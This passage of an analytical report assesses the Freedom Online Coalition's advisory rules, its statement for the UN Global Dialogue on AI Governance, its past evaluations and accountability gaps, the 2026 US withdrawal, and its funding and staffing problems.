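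The advisory network can offer advice at any time if its participants agree on it, or respond to a request from the governments. A request must contain a clear question and a deadline. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2018, updated in 2024 and 2026) requires the governments to acknowledge advice within two working days and later report the outcome. They do not have to accept the advice or give reasons for rejecting it. Advisers have no vote and cannot break silence on a statement.

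The advisory network's own rules state that it "will be offered an opportunity to provide input" while governments are drafting a statement. The coalition's Terms of Reference state only that the network "may" be given this opportunity "if appropriate and practical" when a member proposes a statement. The weaker wording would let a Chair leave the network out in an emergency such as the Iranian shutdown.

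The Steering Committee accepted the previous selection of network participants on condition that the network's rules be reviewed, which suggests that some members were unhappy with how the Support Unit had chosen participants. A committee of Support Unit staff, the network's co-chairs and officials from Switzerland, Estonia and the Netherlands began the review in February 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition then invited applications for a new group to serve from 2026 to 2028.

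### The statement for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United Nations set up the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum where governments and others could exchange views. Its main result was a summary by two co-chairs, so the coalition had no resolution to amend. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and Estonia had chaired the coalition the year before.

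When Switzerland proposed a joint statement with the Advisory Network in February, members suggested emphasising human rights, particularly freedom of expression. They did not decide who would write it, and they pointed out that the Dialogue's co-chairs had to be neutral. Estonia, which sat on the coalition's Steering Committee, would presumably have had to be careful about promoting the text.

The statement appeared in July to coincide with the Dialogue and was much broader than the February suggestion. According to Media Rights Agenda, its main demand was that human rights should guide every part of international AI governance. It said states should not use AI for unlawful surveillance, for censorship or to target journalists and human rights defenders. It also called for protection against AI-generated disinformation and abuse, for AI systems that work in more languages, and for investment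 in developing countries' technical capacity.

CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project on digital governance, lists more specific demands, including human rights impact assessments, meaningful human oversight, independent scrutiny and remedies for people whom AI systems harm. The statement also urged the UN to connect its existing processes, such as the Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's work on AI, rather than build parallel ones.

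Public accounts show that the coalition's advisers endorsed the statement, but not whether its member governments did. Media Rights Agenda identifies the endorsers as Advisory Network members from both the outgoing and the incoming groups, and names no government. CADE attributes the statement to the coalition and does not list endorsers. A consensus statement carries no list of governments, so all 41 members may have adopted the text while their advisers endorsed it by name. If only the advisers endorsed it, a diplomat could cite it as expert advice but not as an agreed position of member governments.

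The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified. Several resemble the coalition's demands. The co-chairs wrote that human rights must be considered throughout the AI life cycle, that developing countries need more capacity, and that existing initiatives should complement one another better.

This is weak evidence of influence. The phrase "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" also appears in the co-chairs' findings, but the UN was already using it as the title of one of the Dialogue's four themes in May, when it was still inviting applications to lead the discussions. The coalition's more distinctive demands are missing from the four areas in the headline findings, which mention neither surveillance nor censorship, though a demand could still appear further down in the summary among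 the points that speakers raised. Human rights come third on the list, with particular attention to children, whereas the coalition wanted them to govern everything else.

Even if the overlap were closer, it would be hard to credit to the Freedom Online Coalition, because other groups were asking for similar things. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions urged the co-chairs to support human rights impact assessments and to acknowledge that international human rights law already applies to AI. They also asked for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, which went beyond the Freedom Online Coalition's reported demands.

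### The São Paulo Guidelines and the case for participation

Switzerland wanted to make multistakeholder work more practical and more common. It was preparing a UN side event for April 2026 on using the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines to carry out the results of WSIS+20. The guidelines came out of NETmundial+10, an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo in April 2024. They are voluntary advice on how to run a consultation, from identifying the people a decision affects to making the decision openly. The advice includes taking account of differences in power between participants.

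The coalition argues that inclusive participation makes policy better and more legitimate. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a proposal for involving the public in the UN Dialogue, goes further, arguing that participation builds "deep public legitimacy", helps to break political and corporate deadlocks, and makes it harder for powerful interests to capture the process. But this argument is about bringing citizens and affected communities into decisions, so it applies less directly to a panel of 30 specialists, who may know a great deal about digital rights without representing the people a policy affects.

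The main objection is that participation is uneven. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* criticises the way organisers can treat inviting each type of participant as a box-ticking exercise. Supposedly global initiatives often include only Western countries, and the companies present tend to be the largest. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* raises a separate problem, that getting a subject onto a summit's agenda has not yet given outside groups meaningful influence over decisions.

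The Dialogue had both problems. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 1,000 outside organisations took part, along with delegations from 163 countries. Yet the five civil society coalitions reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that outside groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI MAP AI Geneva Event Report* also records that participants at a Geneva workshop found international AI forums had not been transparent about how outside input shaped the results.

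The objection also applies to the coalition's own Advisory Network. Its participants are unpaid, and the coalition covers their travel only when it has the money, so people whose employers pay them to work on digital policy can take part more easily. More travel funding would help. For much less money, the coalition could also show what difference the advice made. The network's advice is public by default, so the coalition could publish it beside each finished statement, with a short note on which suggestions the governments accepted and why they rejected the others.

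## Judging whether the strategy works

The coalition can be judged by whether it produces texts, whether others adopt its wording, whether members keep their promises, and whether people end up freer online. There is less evidence on each of these questions than on the one before it.

The coalition produces texts, but the work can be slow. In June 2024 the Support Unit listed five in preparation, besides the next year's programme, and asked the governments in charge of them to discuss which should come first. The minutes, the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #5 2024* (2024), also show that the United Kingdom was finishing a first draft of a statement on internet shutdowns during conflict, which the coalition did not schedule for release until a year later. Members can also agree on sensitive subjects. In March 2023 a set of principles on governments' own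 use of surveillance technology passed the silence procedure without an objection, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Meeting #3* (2023). The principles are voluntary, which probably made them easier to accept.

### The 2016 evaluation and review

As its fifth anniversary approached, the coalition commissioned an independent evaluation. For the resulting report, *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means*, Morgan (2016) interviewed 30 people between September 2015 and January 2016: ten representatives of member governments, seven people from civil society, four from companies, three academics, and six internet freedom experts who had no part in the coalition's work. Morgan also consulted 14 people at the Internet Governance Forum in Brazil and compared the coalition with five similar organisations. The coalition had no editorial control, but it supplied the names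 from which Morgan chose the interviewees in governments and working groups.

Most interviewees wanted the coalition to continue, and 22 of the 30 wanted to keep full membership for governments only. But a majority also complained that it had few concrete results to show. Government representatives most often named better diplomatic coordination as the benefit of membership. Nobody outside government mentioned it, because the coordination happens mostly in private, so the people taking part in it were best placed to judge it.

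Morgan also asked interviewees to rate eight of the coalition's activities from 1 to 5. The working groups, in which governments met outside experts, scored highest, with an average of 4.38. Joint statements scored lowest, at 3.43, and even the government representatives ranked them sixth. The six uninvolved experts rated the Digital Defenders Partnership, the coalition's fund for activists at risk, highest, at 4.40. These ratings are opinions from small groups and do not measure effects, but they raise doubts about a strategy that starts with agreed wording.

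Nine governments ran the coalition's own 18-month strategic review, co-chaired by the United Kingdom and the United States. They drew on Morgan's evaluation, a history by the secretariat and the survey of members. Governments in the survey ranked the working groups fourth, behind an annual meeting, global norms and diplomatic coordination. The Freedom Online Coalition then recommended shaping norms through joint statements, the activity Morgan's interviewees had rated lowest. The mandates of the original working groups ended in 2017.

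The review also softened Morgan's proposals on accountability and funding. Morgan wanted outsiders to be able to raise concerns about a member government, which would have to respond, and suggested reviewing each member's record perhaps every three years. The review proposed only "exploring the possibility" of a way for members to raise concerns about one another. Morgan also recommended multi-year funding commitments and a scale of contributions, with an option to pay nothing so that developing countries would not be put off. The review instead proposed a group to coordinate donors.

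Seventeen of the 30 members attended the Costa Rica meeting where the two co-chairs presented these results, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes (2016). A speaker at the conference that followed argued that "internet freedom starts at home" and that members had to lead by example for their diplomacy to be credible (Consent of the Networked, *Remarks to the Freedom Online Conference opening session*, 2016).

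### What the 2023 rules adopted

The current Terms of Reference meet most of the review's recommendations but leave out the stricter ones from the independent evaluation. Some of the changes date from an earlier revision in 2017.

| Morgan's recommendation | Position under the 2023 Terms of Reference |
|---|---|
| Clarify aims and develop indicators of success | Partly met: a mission and three working methods, but no indicators |
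| Let outsiders raise concerns that a member must answer | Not met: only the Chair or Steering Committee can call for a review |
| Review members' performance periodically | Not met: members report on themselves, and formal reviews have no schedule |
| Consider suspension or removal | Met for removal; no provision for suspension |
| Introduce multi-year funding and tiered contributions | Not met: members pay when they can |
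| Link outside experts' work to the coalition's decisions | Largely met through the Advisory Network |
| Publish clearer membership criteria and more about activities and finances | Met for criteria and minutes; no duty to publish accounts |

The coalition considered a periodic review of its members and decided against it. In March 2023 the United States, then Chair, proposed making self-reporting to the UN's Universal Periodic Review mandatory and replacing the coalition's peer-learning sessions with a "periodic review of member commitments". It said mandatory self-reporting would answer the Advisory Network's concerns about accountability. When Denmark asked how often the reviews would happen, the United States replied that there was no set schedule. The version members adopted in August lists self-reporting among their responsibilities, but it keeps the optional peer learning and drops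 the periodic review.

In 2022, DFRLab described the coalition as a "conceptually important body with disappointing impact", poorly resourced and often overlooked when governments propose new democratic technology alliances. DFRLab based this on public documents and interviews with civil society leaders and former officials. The assessment is good evidence of the coalition's reputation among people who knew it well, but DFRLab did not trace the results of particular statements. Its assessment and Morgan's both predate the 2023 rules, so neither can show whether those rules have helped.

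### Whether others take up the wording

There is some evidence that people use the coalition's texts. A senior adviser at the telecoms company TeliaSonera told Morgan that the Tallinn Agenda let companies talk to governments in their markets about those governments' commitments. In October 2025 member governments told the Advisory Network that its advice on AI and digital public infrastructure had been useful for policymaking and coordination at home. But the network's members were still discussing whether to ask governments how they had used the advice, so the coalition apparently had no regular way of finding out.

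WSIS+20, the UN review that ended in December 2025, looks like a good test of influence outside the coalition. The Netherlands led the work. In September the coalition sent members its proposals and an annex of suggested changes to the Zero Draft, an early version of the outcome document. Members and advisers scheduled calls on 2 October, 11 November and 5 December to discuss successive drafts. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland were considering or planning to include people from outside government in their delegations, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #10 2025* (2025).

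The Freedom Online Coalition told members that the proposals were voluntary resources and did not represent a consensus or an official position, so there is no official list of demands to compare with the outcome. The closest substitute is what members said in Tallinn in October. They broadly supported the Zero Draft, including its language on human rights and multistakeholder participation, but saw room for improvement on children's rights and internet governance. Several thought the European Union could defend the existing text while the coalition pushed for more on human rights, AI and internet governance.

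One result fits these aims. The UN previously had to renew the Internet Governance Forum's mandate, but the forum is "now permanent", according to *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026) by DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de web addresses. A permanent forum open to non-governmental groups suits governments that have promised to strengthen multistakeholder governance, but it would also suit many companies, technical bodies and governments outside the coalition.

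Even a close match between the coalition's proposals and the final document would not prove influence. Members liked much of the Zero Draft before they tried to change it, so those passages may have survived because they were already popular. Many coalition members also belong to the EU, and a diplomat could have argued for the same sentence on behalf of both. Comparing the texts could also miss influence, because if members prevented other governments from weakening a paragraph, its wording would stay the same.

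A better test would be to take phrases from the September annex that were missing from the Zero Draft, find the revision where each first appeared, and identify the delegation that proposed it. Changes on children's rights and internet governance would be the most informative, since members thought the draft was weaker there. The coalition could do this more easily than outsiders because it keeps both papers on the Digital Hub, which it created for internal use, and its members know who asked for what.

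The 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact show more clearly how coordination might work. The Netherlands contacted coalition members that also belong to the G77, the UN's group of developing countries, to seek their support for multistakeholder governance. It found the G77 well coordinated on several parts of the Compact but less aligned on human rights, and planned a call with those members. The theory of change depends on this sort of cross-regional lobbying, though the minutes do not show whether any government changed its position.

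According to the same minutes, Germany had a draft statement on AI governance ready, but the United States and Germany worried that releasing it could interfere with bilateral conversations about the Compact. In this case, the coalition's advocacy conflicted with its coordination. If waiting was better diplomacy, judging the coalition by the number of statements it published would have favoured the wrong choice.

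Members coordinated less closely on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which civil society groups feared governments would use for repression. A month before the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, Estonia did not plan to attend, Germany was undecided, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom planned to attend and stress human rights. The coalition had given members a useful place to compare plans, but it had no joint statement on the ceremony and no common position for members to take to Hanoi.

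### Whether members keep their promises

Some members have done what the coalition criticises in others. The Snowden disclosures concerned two members, the United States and the United Kingdom, and several of Morgan's interviewees said they had made work on internet freedom harder. Government representatives tended to describe this as a problem of defining the coalition's work after Snowden, while people outside government were more likely to call it hypocrisy.

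At the March 2023 meeting, the United Kingdom pointed out that Tunisia, a coalition member, appeared in the digital rights group Access Now's report on internet shutdowns in 2022. Denmark suggested a learning session in light of the situation there. The minutes record no request for a formal review of Tunisia's membership, and it was still a member in April 2026.

Reasonable arguments support this response. An expelled government no longer has to listen to the other members, and officials who want better policies at home may lose a useful ally. Expulsion would also be hard to carry out, since any other member can object. But a formal review could lead to private advice or a deadline for improvement instead of expulsion.

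Self-reporting has not filled the gap, at least in public. In June 2024 the Support Unit was about to send the Steering Committee a proposal for putting self-reporting into practice, but the committee's published minutes from September 2025 to February 2026 do not mention it. The Netherlands pointed out in 2023 that governments rarely discuss internet freedom in the Universal Periodic Review, which makes the review an awkward channel.

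Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, told ministers in October 2025 that addressing backsliding among members was a priority of Estonia's year as Chair (Freedom Online Coalition). The cases above show that joining the coalition does not guarantee good conduct, but they are too few to show whether members behave better or worse than they would have outside it.

### Whether people are freer online

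Freedom House finds that governments are creating new barriers to expression online. The coalition has therefore not reversed the problem it was founded to address, but it may still have helped. Wars, elections, new surveillance tools and changes of government also affect internet freedom, so the decline might have been faster without the coalition, and an improvement would be just as hard to attribute to it. With a staff of three or four, it could have helped in several countries without changing the global trend. Still, after a long decline, it is fair to ask for evidence of particular successes.

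Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy researcher, writes in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (2026) that the coalition's 2022 statement on shutdowns in Iran helped to coordinate pressure on technology companies to provide satellite connections and tools for getting round the blackout. Komaitis reports that Iranian activists said the coalition's support gave companies the political legitimacy to intervene. If true, this would be a complete example of a statement changing what companies did and helping people in a crisis. But Komaitis, who sits on the coalition's Advisory Network, names no company that acted because of the statement, and companies may have been responding to the protests themselves or to individual governments. Records of the companies' decisions at the time would be much stronger evidence.

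The coalition's practical help is easier to assess because a fund can count the activists it supports and ask what happened to them. But several of Morgan's interviewees doubted that the Digital Defenders Partnership needed any connection to the coalition. The partnership's successes would be a stronger argument for funding activists than for the coalition's diplomatic strategy.

### The American withdrawal

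In 2026 the coalition also had to show that it could survive losing its most powerful member. On 7 January President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties that his administration considered "contrary to the interests of the United States". This general reason did not explain what Washington objected to in the coalition. The United States had volunteered the previous December for another year on the Steering Committee (Freedom Online Coalition), so the American officials who dealt with the coalition seem not to have expected the order.

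After the formal notice of 10 February, the Freedom Online Coalition expressed regret and said it remained open to American re-engagement. Its rules allow a departing member to become an observer, but the United States had not done so by April.

Komaitis expected the coalition to survive but lose reach. He thought its statements had carried weight partly because the United States, with its influence over trade, security and development, backed them, and that the US withdrawal would give China more room to promote state control of the internet. He also thought the coalition might benefit by becoming more plural and less exposed to American politics. That is plausible, given how much the Snowden disclosures had damaged the coalition's credibility.

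He appears to have been right that the coalition would survive. Members gathered 26 signatures for the Iran statement while the United States was leaving, and in July the coalition issued its statement for the UN dialogue on AI. Neither shows whether the coalition still has the same influence over non-member governments. With the US withdrawal, the coalition also lost a government that had pushed for stricter accountability inside it as recently as 2023.

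### Money and staff

The coalition had long known that it relied too heavily on American money. It got a secretariat in 2014 because the United States increased an existing grant to Global Partners Digital, and DFRLab found that cuts in American funding disrupted the coalition's work during Trump's first term. In 2016, eight of the ten government representatives Morgan interviewed thought funding was insufficient, and the other two said it was unstable. Two organisations in Morgan's comparison, the Open Government Partnership and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, had revenues of $4.5 million and $5 million in 2014, at least seven times the Support Unit's budget in 2022.

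Members were slow to act on these warnings. The strategic review recommended a funding coordination group in 2016, and the 2017 rules provided for one, but by early 2023 it was dormant. That spring Germany objected to a plan to revive the group, wanting more discussion of how it would make decisions. In June 2024 the group's co-chairs were still writing a work plan, while the United States urged other governments to help the existing funders. Estonia repeated the call for sustainable funding in December 2025, a month before the White House order. Neither the coalition's notice of the withdrawal nor the February minutes give a figure for lost American money, but the 2026 training plan made some extra courses conditional on funding (Freedom Online Coalition).

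Members are also short of staff. Denmark left the Steering Committee at the end of 2025 for lack of resources, although it had helped lead the coalition's work on information integrity. By 10 December, after the coalition had extended the deadline, seven governments, including the United States, had volunteered for the committee's 14 open places. Ten governments attended the first meeting of 2026, two of which, Switzerland and Estonia, had automatic seats (Freedom Online Coalition).

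Attendance at the wider strategy meetings varies a lot. Twenty-nine members attended in Geneva in May 2024 (Freedom Online Coalition, *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting*, 2024), but only 14 attended in Norway in June 2025, alongside 16 advisers (Freedom Online Coalition, 2025). The number of members rose to 27 in Tallinn that October, when the coalition also held a ministerial meeting. Governments seem willing to attend prominent events, but the strategy also needs officials with time between meetings to clear statements, brief diplomats and follow up with other countries.

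### The cancellation of RightsCon

The coalition planned its first strategy meeting of 2026 for 4 and 5 May in Lusaka, Zambia, alongside RightsCon, Access Now's large digital rights conference. RightsCon had never taken place in southern Africa, and the coalition wanted to use the week to reach governments and activists there. It planned a workshop on applying its digital public infrastructure principles, one of its regional dialogues for the anniversary, and practical training on responding to shutdowns.

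The RightsCon conference fell through when many participants had already set out or were about to leave. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Chair Statement on RightsCon Cancellation* (2026), Switzerland called this a "de facto cancellation" and a serious blow to groups already facing funding cuts. It urged all governments to protect open spaces for debate, but did not say who was responsible or criticise Zambia, which is not a member.

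The coalition moved its own meeting entirely online and kept the dates. A group with small running costs and no headquarters can adapt quickly, and officials could still compare positions by video. But it was harder for them to meet local activists or informally persuade hesitant African governments. Those conversations were especially important because the coalition had so few African members.
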